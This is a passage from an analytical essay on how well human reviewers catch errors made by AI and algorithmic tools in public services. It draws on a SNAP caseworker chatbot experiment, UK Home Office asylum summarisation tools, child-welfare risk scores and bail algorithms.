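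The results table is consistent with this calculation. In every band, the caseworkers' final answers were less accurate on average than the chatbot's. The difference was only six points in the lowest band, which may mean little because the band had so few people. It was more than 13 points in the medium band and more than 21 in the highest.

The accuracy of real chatbots already falls in the range where this matters. When researchers tested Nava's chatbot on the 89 questions, it got 85% right. Caseworkers who saw suggestions of similar accuracy got 73.2% right.

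Gosciak and colleagues think that people ignoring good advice is a much larger problem than people following bad advice, at least as chatbots improve. They are right about the number of answers affected, since a chatbot that is 95% accurate gives 19 good suggestions for every bad one. But telling staff to trust the chatbot more would only make them less willing to object, so they would also accept more of its mistakes. Gosciak and colleagues note that there is limited evidence that warnings work, and that they may put people off accurate suggestions too.

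How well the same caseworkers appear to perform also depends on the comparison. *Helping the Helpers*, Digital Government Hub's summary of an evaluation that includes this experiment, reports that the chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, evidently relative to their accuracy without it. That figure is useful to a charity whose advisers would otherwise rely on memory, but it would mislead an agency that plans to let AI prepare decisions and keep a person there as a safeguard.

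### How far the results reach

The people in the experiment advise applicants and do not decide claims. They may cover a dozen or more programmes, and they said only about half of the questions resembled situations they met day to day. Government eligibility workers have more training in food assistance and might catch more errors, but the questions came from mistakes that agencies had made, so these workers can make them too. They are also about to get similar tools. Code for America (2026), a nonprofit that works on public services, has announced a partnership with Anthropic to build tools based on Claude models for government caseworkers, starting with SNAP.

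The questions were hypothetical, and the multiple-choice format made them easier in one respect, because the right answer was always on the screen. When the researchers asked Nava's chatbot the same questions without answer choices, it got only 76% right. A caseworker in a real office would also have to describe the client's situation to the chatbot, and could leave out a fact that affects the answer.

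Each accuracy level below 96% had only five to eight participants, so the results for broad ranges of accuracy are more trustworthy than the exact point where the plateau begins. Although 37% of all participants failed the attention check, excluding them makes little difference, and Gosciak and colleagues argue that distracted participants may fairly represent workers in a busy office. The study used the most plausible wrong suggestions, which may have made the chatbot's errors harder to spot than usual, though the errors that remain in a well-tested system may also be plausible.

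The ban on outside help most limits what the experiment can tell an organisation about review, because its subjects had only their memory and the suggestion. A caseworker who consulted the policy manual might do much better. But in the survey that accompanied the experiment, about 43% of caseworkers said they used policy manuals once a month or less, while about 63% said they used Google at least once a day.

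### A renewal rule that many states got wrong

A manual or a programme's own procedures can also contain the same mistake that a reviewer is supposed to catch. Something close to this happened in 2023 in two public health insurance programmes in the United States: Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes, and the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP), which covers children whose families earn somewhat more. The programmes were using ordinary eligibility software, not AI.

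During the covid-19 pandemic, states kept people enrolled without the usual checks. When this arrangement ended, they had to find out who still qualified. Federal regulations require a state to try first to renew each person's coverage from reliable information it already holds, such as wage records. The state may send the person a form only if that information is insufficient.

The word "person" matters because members of the same family can have different income limits. In most states, the limit for adults in the main income-based category is 133% of the federal poverty level or lower, while the median state covers children up to 255%. In a state with those limits, a family of two parents and two children might have an income of 180% of the poverty level. The wage records are enough to renew the children, but the state may need more information about the parents, so it sends them a form.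 If the parents don't return it, they may lose their coverage, but the children should keep theirs.

Many states' systems treated the household as a unit. When the parents needed a form, the system required one for everybody, and if no form came back, the children also lost their coverage. *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), a letter of 30 August from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) to state Medicaid directors, attributes this to "incorrect systems programing or other operations". CMS, the federal agency in charge of both programmes, told states to test the renewal logic in their systems, restore coverage to everyone affected and pause terminations that might be wrong.

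Three weeks later, 30 states had reported the fault and nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage, according to CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023). HFMA's *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries* gives the count as 29 states and the District of Columbia.

State staff had not stopped the fault before it reached this scale. *Individual/household determinations*, a guide by the US Digital Service, a federal technology team, reports that the team first identified the defect while giving several states technical help. CMS's letter and press release do not establish how many of these terminations a caseworker had approved, or whether any caseworker had objected, so we can't use the episode to estimate how often caseworkers catch such errors. It does show that a wrongly coded rule can survive in offices where people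 work with that rule every day.

One likely reason is that each case would have looked normal. The file would show that the state had sent a form and nobody had replied by the deadline. A caseworker who checked these facts would find them correct. To see the mistake, she would have to ask why the children had needed a form and compare the answer with the federal regulation.

Her own office's instructions might not have helped. CMS told states to review their operating procedures, forms and notices as well as their software, because the mistake could be in any of them. If the procedures had the same misreading as the software and treated the household as a unit, a caseworker who checked them would have concluded that the system was correct. It isn't clear that state officials regarded the rule as settled. CMS called the requirements "longstanding", but NAMD, the association of state Medicaid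 directors, said in its response that the issue "has not emerged previously".

Human review did become part of the remedy. Until a state fixed its system, CMS let it continue renewals if staff reviewed every multi-person household that had not returned a form and manually renewed the members who still qualified. These staff had the correct rule and an instruction to apply it to each household member, both of which a caseworker in the ordinary process may have lacked. The reviews were expensive, and CMS accepted that they might not be feasible in states with many affected people. It offered other options, including pausing renewals altogether or extending affected people's coverage for up to 12 months.

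### What usable policy information looks like

The caseworker whose screen shows "medical travel not deductible" could check that line against the rule if the screen also showed the exact passage the system relied on, its source document, the dates it applies and any exceptions.

The wording of the passage lets her compare the rule's conditions with the woman's circumstances. A paraphrase isn't enough, because the model that misapplied the rule may also have written the paraphrase. With the document's name and section, she can confirm that the rule exists and check whether she is reading a federal regulation or a local instruction that may misstate it. That difference would have mattered in the Medicaid case, where the local procedures might have been wrong too.

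Nava reports that fear of outdated rules discouraged some caseworkers in its pilot from using its chatbot, and that they wanted a visible "last updated" date on every answer. Such a date is useful, but it can mislead if it only records when the page or database was last refreshed. For example, a database updated in August may contain a rule that takes effect on 1 October, while an application from September may still fall under the old rule. The caseworker needs to know when the rule itself starts and stops applying.

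Exceptions are the hardest part to supply, because they are often in another paragraph or chapter. A system can quote the general rule correctly and leave out the sentence that changes the answer. In the taxi case, the quotation has to include the condition about age, or at least point to it. A reviewer should also be able to search the manual herself. If she can only follow the links the system offers, her reading is limited by the same search that missed the exception.

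Quality control can start earlier, with the choice of documents. Nava describes using hand-picked sources and direct citations to make its chatbot's answers trustworthy. Selecting the sources should reduce the risk that the chatbot uses an obsolete or irrelevant document, as long as somebody keeps the selection up to date.

### Whether citations help people catch mistakes

Gosciak and colleagues recommend word-for-word citations of policy documents so that caseworkers can find the correct answer themselves. Their experiment did not test this, because its suggestions carried no citations, unlike the answers of Nava's real chatbot. They say they are now studying whether citations improve caseworkers' accuracy.

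Evidence from other fields gives some reason to doubt that merely including a citation helps. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with no citation, one citation or five. Some citations were relevant and others were random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

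That last result could mean that people lost trust because they found that the sources were poor, or that people who were already suspicious were more likely to check them. Ding and colleagues measured trust, not whether anyone found an error. If links reassure a reviewer and she doesn't open them, she may accept more wrong rules than she would have without them.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), an audit of six AI models' answers about the news, found that how often a model cited sources was also a poor guide to how often it was right. When the researchers asked for sources, 84.7% to 98.3% of responses, depending on the model, included at least one link.

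*Attribution Gradients* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from a lab study of citations that readers can open in stages. Readers see the supporting excerpt beside the claim and can then expand the excerpt's own citations to see the evidence behind it. Participants who used these features to revise AI-written claims made substantially better revisions than those who used a tool for chatting with papers, with about the same effort. Revising a claim is closer to a reviewer's job than rating one's trust in it, because a reviser usually has to find out what is wrong first. But benefits rules raise additional difficulties, such as effective dates and conflicts between state and federal documents.

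To find out whether citations help caseworkers in benefits offices catch wrong suggestions, researchers would have to give them wrong suggestions with different kinds of citation. Some would lead to the passage that refutes the suggestion, and others to an obsolete rule or a rule for another group. Researchers would also have to count the correct suggestions that caseworkers reject after reading the source, and measure how long the reading takes. The caseworkers in Los Angeles spent well under a minute on a typical question, which leaves little time to open a manual and read around the quoted paragraph.

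## When the reviewer lacks the facts of the case

A caseworker who finds the right rule still has to apply it to the right facts. In some offices, an AI system now summarizes the interview transcript, medical reports and letters for her. If the summary misleads her, she can apply the rule correctly and still decide the case wrongly.

Suppose a man asks for asylum in the United Kingdom. He tells the interviewer that the police in his country detained him in 2019 and again in 2021, and that the second time they asked about his brother, who belongs to an opposition party. He also mentions losing his job. He is certain of the years but hesitates over some exact dates. The transcript is 50 pages long, and an AI system condenses it to one page.

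### How a summary can mislead

The summary may contain a false statement, such as that the applicant was detained once in 2012. AI systems can also invent whole documents. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), a second-hand account of a magazine article, describes a July 2026 case. A judge accused the Home Office, the interior ministry that decides asylum claims, of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused a Moroccan woman and her child. It isn't clear which AI tool the officials used.

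A summary may also omit a fact, for instance by mentioning the detention in 2019 but not the one in 2021. Everything on the page is then true, but the caseworker doesn't learn that the police came back for him, or why.

A summary can mislead the reviewer through its choice of details, even when no single missing detail matters much. Suppose the man gave twelve dates in the interview and hesitated over three of them. If the summary includes only those three, he looks like an unreliable witness.

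An account can mislead through emphasis even when it leaves nothing out. If it mentions both detentions but opens with the lost job, the caseworker may take the man for someone who came to find work. Small changes in wording can have a similar effect, such as when "I don't remember the exact day" becomes "he could not say when this happened".

Every summary leaves things out, so an omission is an error only if the missing fact bears on the decision. Whether it does can depend on information from outside the transcript. The caseworker may see that the question about the brother matters only after reading that the police in that country arrest relatives of party members. A system that summarises the interview without this information may well leave the question out.

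### Why omissions are hard to notice

The caseworker can check a false statement by searching the transcript for "2012", or by noticing that the man was still at primary school then, but an omission gives her nothing to search for. If the summary leaves out his second detention, it may be word for word the same as the summary for a man the police detained only once. Someone who has only the summary can't tell the two men apart, just as the benefits caseworker couldn't tell misread birth years from correct ones.

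Checking for omissions also takes longer than checking for false statements. Suppose the page contains 20 statements, each with a reference to the transcript that takes a minute to check. The caseworker can check them all in 20 minutes, but to make sure that nothing important is missing, she has to read all 50 pages of the transcript. The references don't shorten that work, and finding 20 of them correct may make her too confident in the page.

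An office can make some omissions easier to catch by requiring the system to fill in fixed headings and write "none" where it finds nothing. An omitted detention then appears as a false statement, such as "detentions after 2019: none", which the caseworker can check. This works only for facts that the form's designer thought to ask about.

A person who was at the interview may notice an omission without reading the transcript. The applicant knows what he said, and a caseworker who interviewed him may remember it. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the UK's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reports the inspectorate's July 2025 survey of asylum decision-makers. Of the 252 who answered, 73% said they always or often worked on an "interview-decide" model, which appears to mean that the same official conducts the interview and decides the claim. That official's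 memory is independent information, but it fades if months pass before the decision.

### No access and no time

Some reviewers can't open the original file. A caseworker may lack permission, or the transcript may be in another department's database. More time or training won't help her find the second detention. She can catch the mistake only if the summary contradicts itself or someone tells her about it, so the office has to give her access to the file or to another source.

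Other reviewers can open the file but have no time to read it. This problem is harder to see from outside, because the office can truthfully claim that its staff have access to everything.

Suppose an insurer's software compares the treatment on each bill with the patient's diagnosis, proposes refusing the bill when they don't match, and sends the proposals to a doctor in batches of 50. She can open every medical file, but reading one takes ten minutes and she has an hour for the whole batch. She reads six files and signs the other 44 refusals unread. If the software's mistakes show only in the files and she picks files at random, she will catch at most 12% of them on average.

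Her effect on the number of errors shrinks in the same proportion. Let o be the share of files she opens, and let h′ and f′ be her catch rate and false override rate in those files. If she approves everything else, the share of all cases in which she removes an error, after subtracting the errors she adds, is

o·[p·h′ − (1 − p)·f′]

where p is again the system's error rate. Take the informed reviewer from the earlier table (h′ = 70%, f′ = 3%) and a system that errs in 8% of cases. If she opens every file, she reduces the errors in 10,000 cases by 284. If she opens 12% of them, she reduces the errors by only 34, from 800 to 766. She is still a safeguard, but a very weak one, although her signature is on all 10,000 decisions.

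A reviewer could catch more mistakes by opening the files most likely to contain them, if something on her screen indicates which files those are. A rare diagnosis might, but usually nothing on the screen shows that a fact is missing.

### The Home Office's summary tool

The Home Office has introduced two AI tools to save its asylum staff time. Asylum Case Summarisation uses a large language model to condense interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises information about the applicant's country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes small pilots of both tools between May and December 2024.

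The summary tool's pilot ran for two eight-week phases in two of the units that decide claims. Sixty decision-makers used the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second. Each phase also had a comparison group of 15 who worked without it.

Technical specialists checked every summary for accuracy before a decision-maker could use it. They judged 9% to be inaccurate or incomplete and removed them from the pilot, and those cases continued in the usual way. Decision-makers received the remaining summaries to help them work through the transcript. The summaries didn't refer to passages in the transcript because the designers chose to keep the pilot technically simple.

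Decision-makers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes with the tool and 72 without it. The lack of references reduced the benefit for some users, who said they saved little time.

Only 26 people answered the survey after the first phase. Of these, 77% felt the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in it. The Home Office left out the survey after the second phase because only six people replied.

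Officials then checked a sample of decisions from both groups for quality. A similar proportion in each group met the standard, and the officials did not trace any of the failures to the tool.

### What the pilot could not test

This result can't show whether decision-makers catch bad summaries, because the specialists had already removed the ones they found. Suppose the system produces 1,000 summaries, of which 90 are bad. In the pilot, decision-makers would have seen the other 910. The quality check would have come out the same whether they could have caught all 90, half of them or none. A few bad summaries may have slipped past the specialists, but nobody recorded which ones they were or what the decision-makers did with them.

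The pilot was also so small that it could have missed substantial harm. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. According to Tuckett's figures, only 51% of routinely sampled decisions in the year to March 2025 were satisfactory. If about half of all decisions pass, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 11 percentage points between groups of these sizes, even if officials had checked every logged case. They checked only a sample, so chance could produce an even larger difference. If the bad summaries had stayed in the pilot and every one had led to a failed decision, the pass rate would have dropped by at most nine points, which the pilot could easily have missed.

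The Home Office also interviewed 11 users, and none felt that a summary had influenced their decision. This is weak evidence, because people may not notice such an influence. A decision-maker who never learns of the second detention has no reason to think the summary misled her. The caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment were similarly poor judges of their chatbot.

The 23 minutes saved may or may not come from reading less of the record. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026), then the minister responsible for asylum, stated that decision-makers must read all the evidence about a claimant before they decide. If they do, they have access to everything the summary leaves out. Illingworth (2026) objects in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the time saved is time that would have been spent reading the transcript, so the summary saves time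 only to the extent that it replaces the record.

That conclusion is too strong. People can read a long document faster when they already know what it is about, and some users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. But participants logged their own times, and the published results don't include how many pages anyone read. The time saved could come from faster reading, which does little harm, or from skipped pages, which might include the second detention.

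### The policy search tool

A decision-maker needs country notes to judge whether the harm an applicant fears is likely, though the notes don't describe any one applicant. With Asylum Policy Search, she types a question into a chat window and gets a summary of the relevant notes. In its pilot, 50 decision-makers used the tool and 30 worked without it. Users saved an average of 37 minutes per case, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. The quality of sampled decisions was again similar in both groups.

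The Home Office designed this tool so that decision-makers need to open the full policy note before deciding. Users reported that the tool gave enough information and references for 82% of queries. They could therefore trace an answer back to its source, which wasn't possible with the interview summaries.

Access to the full note protects a decision-maker better against a misquoted passage than against an omitted one. If she asks about members of an opposition party, the tool may direct her to the correct passage on members but not to another about their relatives. Even if she opens the full note, she may read only the part that matches the answer.

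Tuckett found that the search tool's effectiveness and reliability varied. His survey also asked decision-makers whether the AI tools they had used gave accurate and relevant information. Among the 138 who thought the question applied to them, 52% agreed and 15% disagreed. Some had used other AI tools, so the answers don't describe the search tool alone. Inspectors also found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. This suggests that a department can't learn how AI shapes its case files by studying only the tools it has approved.

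### After the rollout

The Home Office gave the search tool to all asylum decision-makers in July 2025. On 20 April 2026, Norris answered a question in Parliament about error rates by citing the 9% from the summary tool's pilot. A week later, the summary tool went into live use.

Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights and wants a ban on AI in immigration decisions, published *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* in October 2026. Its investigation relied mainly on parliamentary questions, letters from ministers and freedom of information requests. It found that Home Office specialists had checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July, and that the error rate in their sample was higher than in the pilot.

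Illingworth takes the figures behind this claim from the Home Office's answer to an information request. Specialists checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The other 19 did neither, presumably because the specialists wanted another opinion. Summaries that fail or that someone flags go to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed.

The error rate therefore depends on which review is used. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaign group's figures of 22% for the first review and 15% for the second (30 of all 203 summaries). If the specialists chose the summaries at random, the true rate by the second review's standard is probably between 10% and 20%. That is above the pilot's 9%, but it doesn't prove that the tool has become less accurate, because the pilot's check used a different standard.

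In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. After the rollout, according to the Home Office answer that Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a score of 2 or below for factual consistency. They also score its relevance, which includes whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a summary can't fail because of a low relevance score. A summary that leaves out the 2021 detention could therefore pass if everything in it is true and it helps orient the decision-maker. The official failure rate may understate omissions, which are the errors she is least able to notice.

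Open Rights Group got the 0.3% figure by dividing the 203 checks by an estimated 70,000 cases over four months, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. A random sample of 203 estimates the error rate about as well whether it comes from 7,000 summaries or 70,000, so a small share doesn't make a sample useless.

In the pilot, specialists checked every summary before use. If the estimate is right, about 997 in every 1,000 summaries now go without that check, so decision-makers have to catch the errors that specialists caught in the pilot. The sample's failure rates suggest that specialists would fail roughly 150 to 220 of every 1,000 summaries.

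There is little evidence on whether they do. Alsherif and Deen (2026) report in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, that caseworkers don't have to verify the output against the original material. This is compatible with Norris's statement that they must read all the evidence, because a person can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary. The department checks whether the decision-maker considered all the documents, but Illingworth reports that these quality checks don't cover the summary itself.

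Staff can report bad summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. A decision-maker may notice a mistake, rely on the transcript instead and tell nobody, so the Home Office can't use the inbox to find out how often summaries are wrong or how often staff notice the mistakes.

Border staff reported far more errors after the Home Office introduced Helios, a database for border checks, in October 2024. A dedicated team had corrected inaccurate records under the previous system but could no longer do so. Border staff couldn't amend the records themselves, even when they recognised an error, and some may not have known how to report mistakes. A temporary reporting system followed a year later. By March 2026, staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records, according to *Home Office reprimanded after personal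 information failings at UK border*, a notice from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

The two channels cover different work, so their totals aren't directly comparable. Still, one likely reason for the gap is that a traveller can protest on the spot when an officer stops them because of a wrong record. The asylum applicant is the person best able to notice that the summary omits the detention, but can't point it out because the Home Office doesn't show claimants the summary or tell them that it has used AI in their cases.

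The Home Office rejects the suggestion that AI decides claims. Its spokesperson told WIRED, in a statement that Bot Mutiny reproduces, that trained caseworkers make the decisions and use the tools only to help them navigate interview records and policy information. The spokesperson also said that the department regularly monitors the tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations. Those evaluations would be more informative if they included what decision-makers did with summaries that specialists had judged bad.

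Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and has asked for an independent inspection. By 27 October 2026, the borders inspectorate had requested more information from the group but had not announced a decision, and it would not confirm which topics it was considering for the following year. The tools may change before any inspection takes place. The group reports that both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, while WIRED describes the model as GPT-4, which OpenAI plans to retire in January. If the Home Office has to switch models, it will need to measure the error rate again.

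### What inspectors found before the summary tool

Asylum decisions often rested on poor evidence before the Home Office introduced its AI summary tool. In August and September 2025, a Home Office casework team sampled 47 of 348 decisions to grant asylum. According to Tuckett, 37 of the 47 (79%) contained too little evidence for a decision and were therefore likely to be incorrect. AI summaries are not a plausible cause, since the Home Office didn't introduce the tool for general use until April 2026 and only six of the 252 decision-makers in the July survey had used it.

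Tuckett calls this a limited exercise, and it doesn't mean that 79% of asylum decisions are wrong. The sample contained only grants, and someone granted asylum on thin evidence may still qualify for it. Routine checks over the year to October 2025 rated 54% of decisions satisfactory, 40% unsatisfactory but with the correct outcome, and 6% unsatisfactory with the wrong outcome. These figures leave plenty of room for improvement, but they suggest that far fewer than 79% of outcomes are wrong.

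The findings help to show the kind of review process to which the summary tool was added. In the inspectorate's survey, 84% of decision-makers said that senior managers put the quantity of their work first, and 86% disagreed that their targets were at the right level. Managers raised productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the main decision-making units was meeting its quality target. Decision-makers typically left the role after about 11 months. These officials can open the transcript, but they have good reason to spend little time on it, and many won't have the experience to guess what a summary has left out.

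They also get little chance to learn from mistakes. Tuckett found that appeal hearings produced no regular feedback on the quality of the original decisions. A decision-maker who misses the second detention and refuses the claim may never hear that a judge considered that detention decisive.

Even reading the whole transcript won't reveal facts that never came out in the interview. In the case files, inspectors found that some interviewers asked applicants to limit their answers and did not explore important facts properly. More than three-quarters of the decision-makers surveyed disagreed that the two-hour target left enough time for a thorough interview. The Home Office replied that since November 2024 its rules have allowed up to three hours where necessary. If the interviewer cut the man off before his account reached 2021, the caseworker won't find the second detention in the transcript.

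## Context and exceptions that the system does not see

Many people want a human in the loop because they think AI can't understand context. They may mean that the system lacks a fact, that whoever wrote the rule didn't foresee the case, or that a person ought to make the decision however well the system would make it. An office needs to know which of these concerns its reviewer is meant to address, because each requires the reviewer to do something different.

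The file on the woman who missed a SNAP deadline because she was in hospital is missing a fact. Once someone adds her stay, her case is easy to judge.

Suppose three families lose their homes in a fire and move into a church hall with one kitchen. They cook dinner together from shared supplies but buy their own breakfasts and baby food. SNAP generally treats people who live together and buy and prepare food together as one household and counts their combined income. A caseworker could know everything about that kitchen and still not know whether it serves one household or three, because whoever wrote the rule didn't have such a place in mind. Someone has to work out what the rule is for, choose a reading, and apply the same reading to the next families in a church hall.

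A hardship waiver is a different kind of case. Suppose an agency mistakenly overpaid a man by $2,400 and wants the money back, but may waive the debt if repayment would cause him undue hardship. The file contains his income, rent and savings, and a letter about his daughter's asthma. No fact is missing, and the rule covers his situation, but its drafters deliberately left the answer to judgement. People may want a human to decide his case because they believe a human would judge hardship more accurately, which researchers could test. They may instead believe that the agency owes him a human decision even if a human would be no more accurate.

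### The broken leg

The standard example of a missing fact comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared expert judgement with formulas. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should drop the prediction, even if the formula is excellent. Broken legs are so rare that the formula's data may not include any, but we don't need data to know that someone who has just broken his leg is unlikely to go to the cinema.

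The example works because a hospital stay that covers the deadline is a decisive fact that is easy to verify. A caseworker's feeling that an applicant is honest is not a fact of this kind, although it may seem just as good a reason to make an exception.

Meehl accepted that a formula can miss a decisive fact, such as a broken leg, but he warned that people who are free to override it see too many such exceptions. This mistake is easy to make when real exceptions are rare. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 applications because documents arrived late, and 40 of the applicants had good cause. A caseworker phones all 1,000 and excuses anyone who sounds sincere. She excuses 32 of the 40 with good cause, but also 96 (10%) of the other 960. Only a quarter of her exceptions are justified, and the number of wrong decisions rises from 40 to 104.

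A second caseworker makes an exception only when a hospital letter or similar document covers the date. She excuses 28 people with good cause and about 5 without it, so about 85% of her exceptions are justified. She misses more deserving applicants than her colleague does but makes far fewer errors overall, 17 in total.

When the decision is yes or no and both errors count equally, overrides help only if more than half of the claimed exceptions are real. If a wrongful refusal does w times as much harm as a wrongful approval, the share of real exceptions among the refusals a caseworker overturns must exceed 1/(1 + w). At w = 3 the threshold is a quarter, so the first caseworker's overrides prevent exactly as much harm as they cause. An office that considers wrongful refusals much more harmful can therefore accept weaker evidence for an exception, but it still has to check how often its exceptions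 are real.

Later research mostly favoured formulas. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* cites Meehl's 1996 preface, which reports that no more than 5% of 136 studies comparing clinical and statistical prediction favoured the clinician. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) analysed 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, and in their most stringent sample statistical methods were 13% more accurate. These studies generally compared a person's predictions with a formula's. A reviewer who sees the formula's answer and changes it only occasionally has an easier job, so she might improve on a formula that predicts better than she does alone.

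### When a hotline score was wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how reviewers respond when a real system goes wrong. Workers at the county's child welfare hotline take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses hundreds of items of administrative data to produce a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the risk that the authorities will remove a child from home or that someone will report the family again. If the score for removal risk was 18 or higher, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

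The county later discovered that its live database queries had been returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. Most of the errors were small. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. They used 27,575 records, one for each child in each report, from before and after the county introduced the tool.

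Workers followed the score less when it was wrong. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. When the correct score required an investigation unless a supervisor agreed otherwise, workers investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

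Workers were not as good at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. Below the highest scores, overestimates had little visible effect on their decisions.

The workers could also draw on the call itself, which the tool didn't use, and on the county's data system, where they could look up a family's correct history even while a fault caused the tool to read zeros. They knew how to read these records because they had done the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

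The workers may not have noticed anything wrong with the scores. A worker who paid little attention to the score and judged from the call and the records would produce the same pattern, because the records also determine the correct score. A child at risk is equally well protected either way, but the office should know that this protection came from workers having information besides the score, and that it could be lost if the office replaced the records with a summary from the tool that produced the scores.

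The corrected score is also a prediction, so a decision that agrees with it may still be wrong. Investigators' findings from their visits give some further support. For displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case in more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. The study compares the workers' decisions under correct and incorrect scores, but it doesn't establish whether they did better than the tool would have done alone.

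### A trial in child protection

Grimon and Mills's *Better Together?* (2025) comes closer to that comparison. It reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. A tool scored each child's risk of removal from home, mainly from the household's past involvement with child protection. It didn't use the new allegation, because the text of incoming reports never reached the state servers that ran the tool. Every team therefore had information that the tool lacked.

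Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned the families of 4,681 children either to teams that could see the score or to teams that could not. The same workers handled both kinds of case. The researchers followed the children through hospital records. Admissions for injuries were 21% lower when teams could see the score, at about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17. This difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard, but an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also lower, by 0.05 standard deviations, and that difference is narrowly significant.

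The teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated about 30% of children with or without it, and they didn't investigate those with high scores more often than before. But the children they decided not to visit came to less harm afterwards than those left unvisited by teams without the score, so the teams had become better at telling who was in danger. Their notes mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time somewhat more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of the past freed the workers to think about how it bore on the current allegation.

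Whether the teams were a safeguard depends on how the tool would have done without them. The law did not allow the tool to decide, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, generously to the tool, that children whom the teams had investigated but the tool would have passed over would have been no worse off without a visit. Teams with the score still did better under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that the score helped the workers but weaker evidence that the workers improved on the score, and it compared them with a tool that had no information about the allegation.

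### Explaining away a score

Every tool leaves something out, so it is easy to name something that a tool has missed. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed recordings of similar team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports of maltreatment. Some teams had access to a risk score, which they were supposed to open after their first discussion and then take into account.

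The workers had plenty of context that the tool lacked. They knew which callers were usually reliable and which services a family was already using. They could tell from a report that a divorce had set off a parent's drinking, or that the parents had been sober for two weeks. In one case, a team thought the score was too high because it counted old allegations against a parent the child didn't stay with overnight. Several of these facts could be good reasons to override the score.

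But Eiermann and colleagues observed workers raising such objections only when the score disagreed with the team's view, although a tool that ignores a divorce does so whether or not the team agrees with the score. They found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and no significant association between scores and decisions overall.

Some workers also expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool didn't use criminal records. A worker who makes this mistake may count the record twice, or give it too little weight because they think the score already includes it.

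The recordings don't show whether the teams or the scores were right, because the study didn't follow the children afterwards. The tool was also new, and staff had little training in how it worked. Still, the scores offer no protection if a team explains away every one it doesn't like. Teams would do better to ask whether the missing fact would change the answer, including when they like the score.

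### Sixty-two bail judges

Bail decisions allow a more direct comparison between a reviewer and the system alone, because the law gives judges a narrow aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States between 2016 and 2020. Judges there must release most defendants before trial while keeping down missed court dates and new arrests. An algorithm adds up points for factors such as age, criminal record and current charges, and recommends release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

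Two problems make it hard to judge these overrides. First, a strict judge will have fewer missed court dates than a lenient one simply because she releases fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, lowest scores first. Second, nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But cases reached the judges almost at random, depending on who was on shift, so lenient judges released many defendants of the kind that strict judges detained. The researchers used how those defendants behaved to estimate the missing outcomes.

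On average, the judges did worse than the algorithm. Missed court dates and new arrests were 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) more common than they would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges underperformed it, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. About six judges, or 10%, did better than the algorithm.

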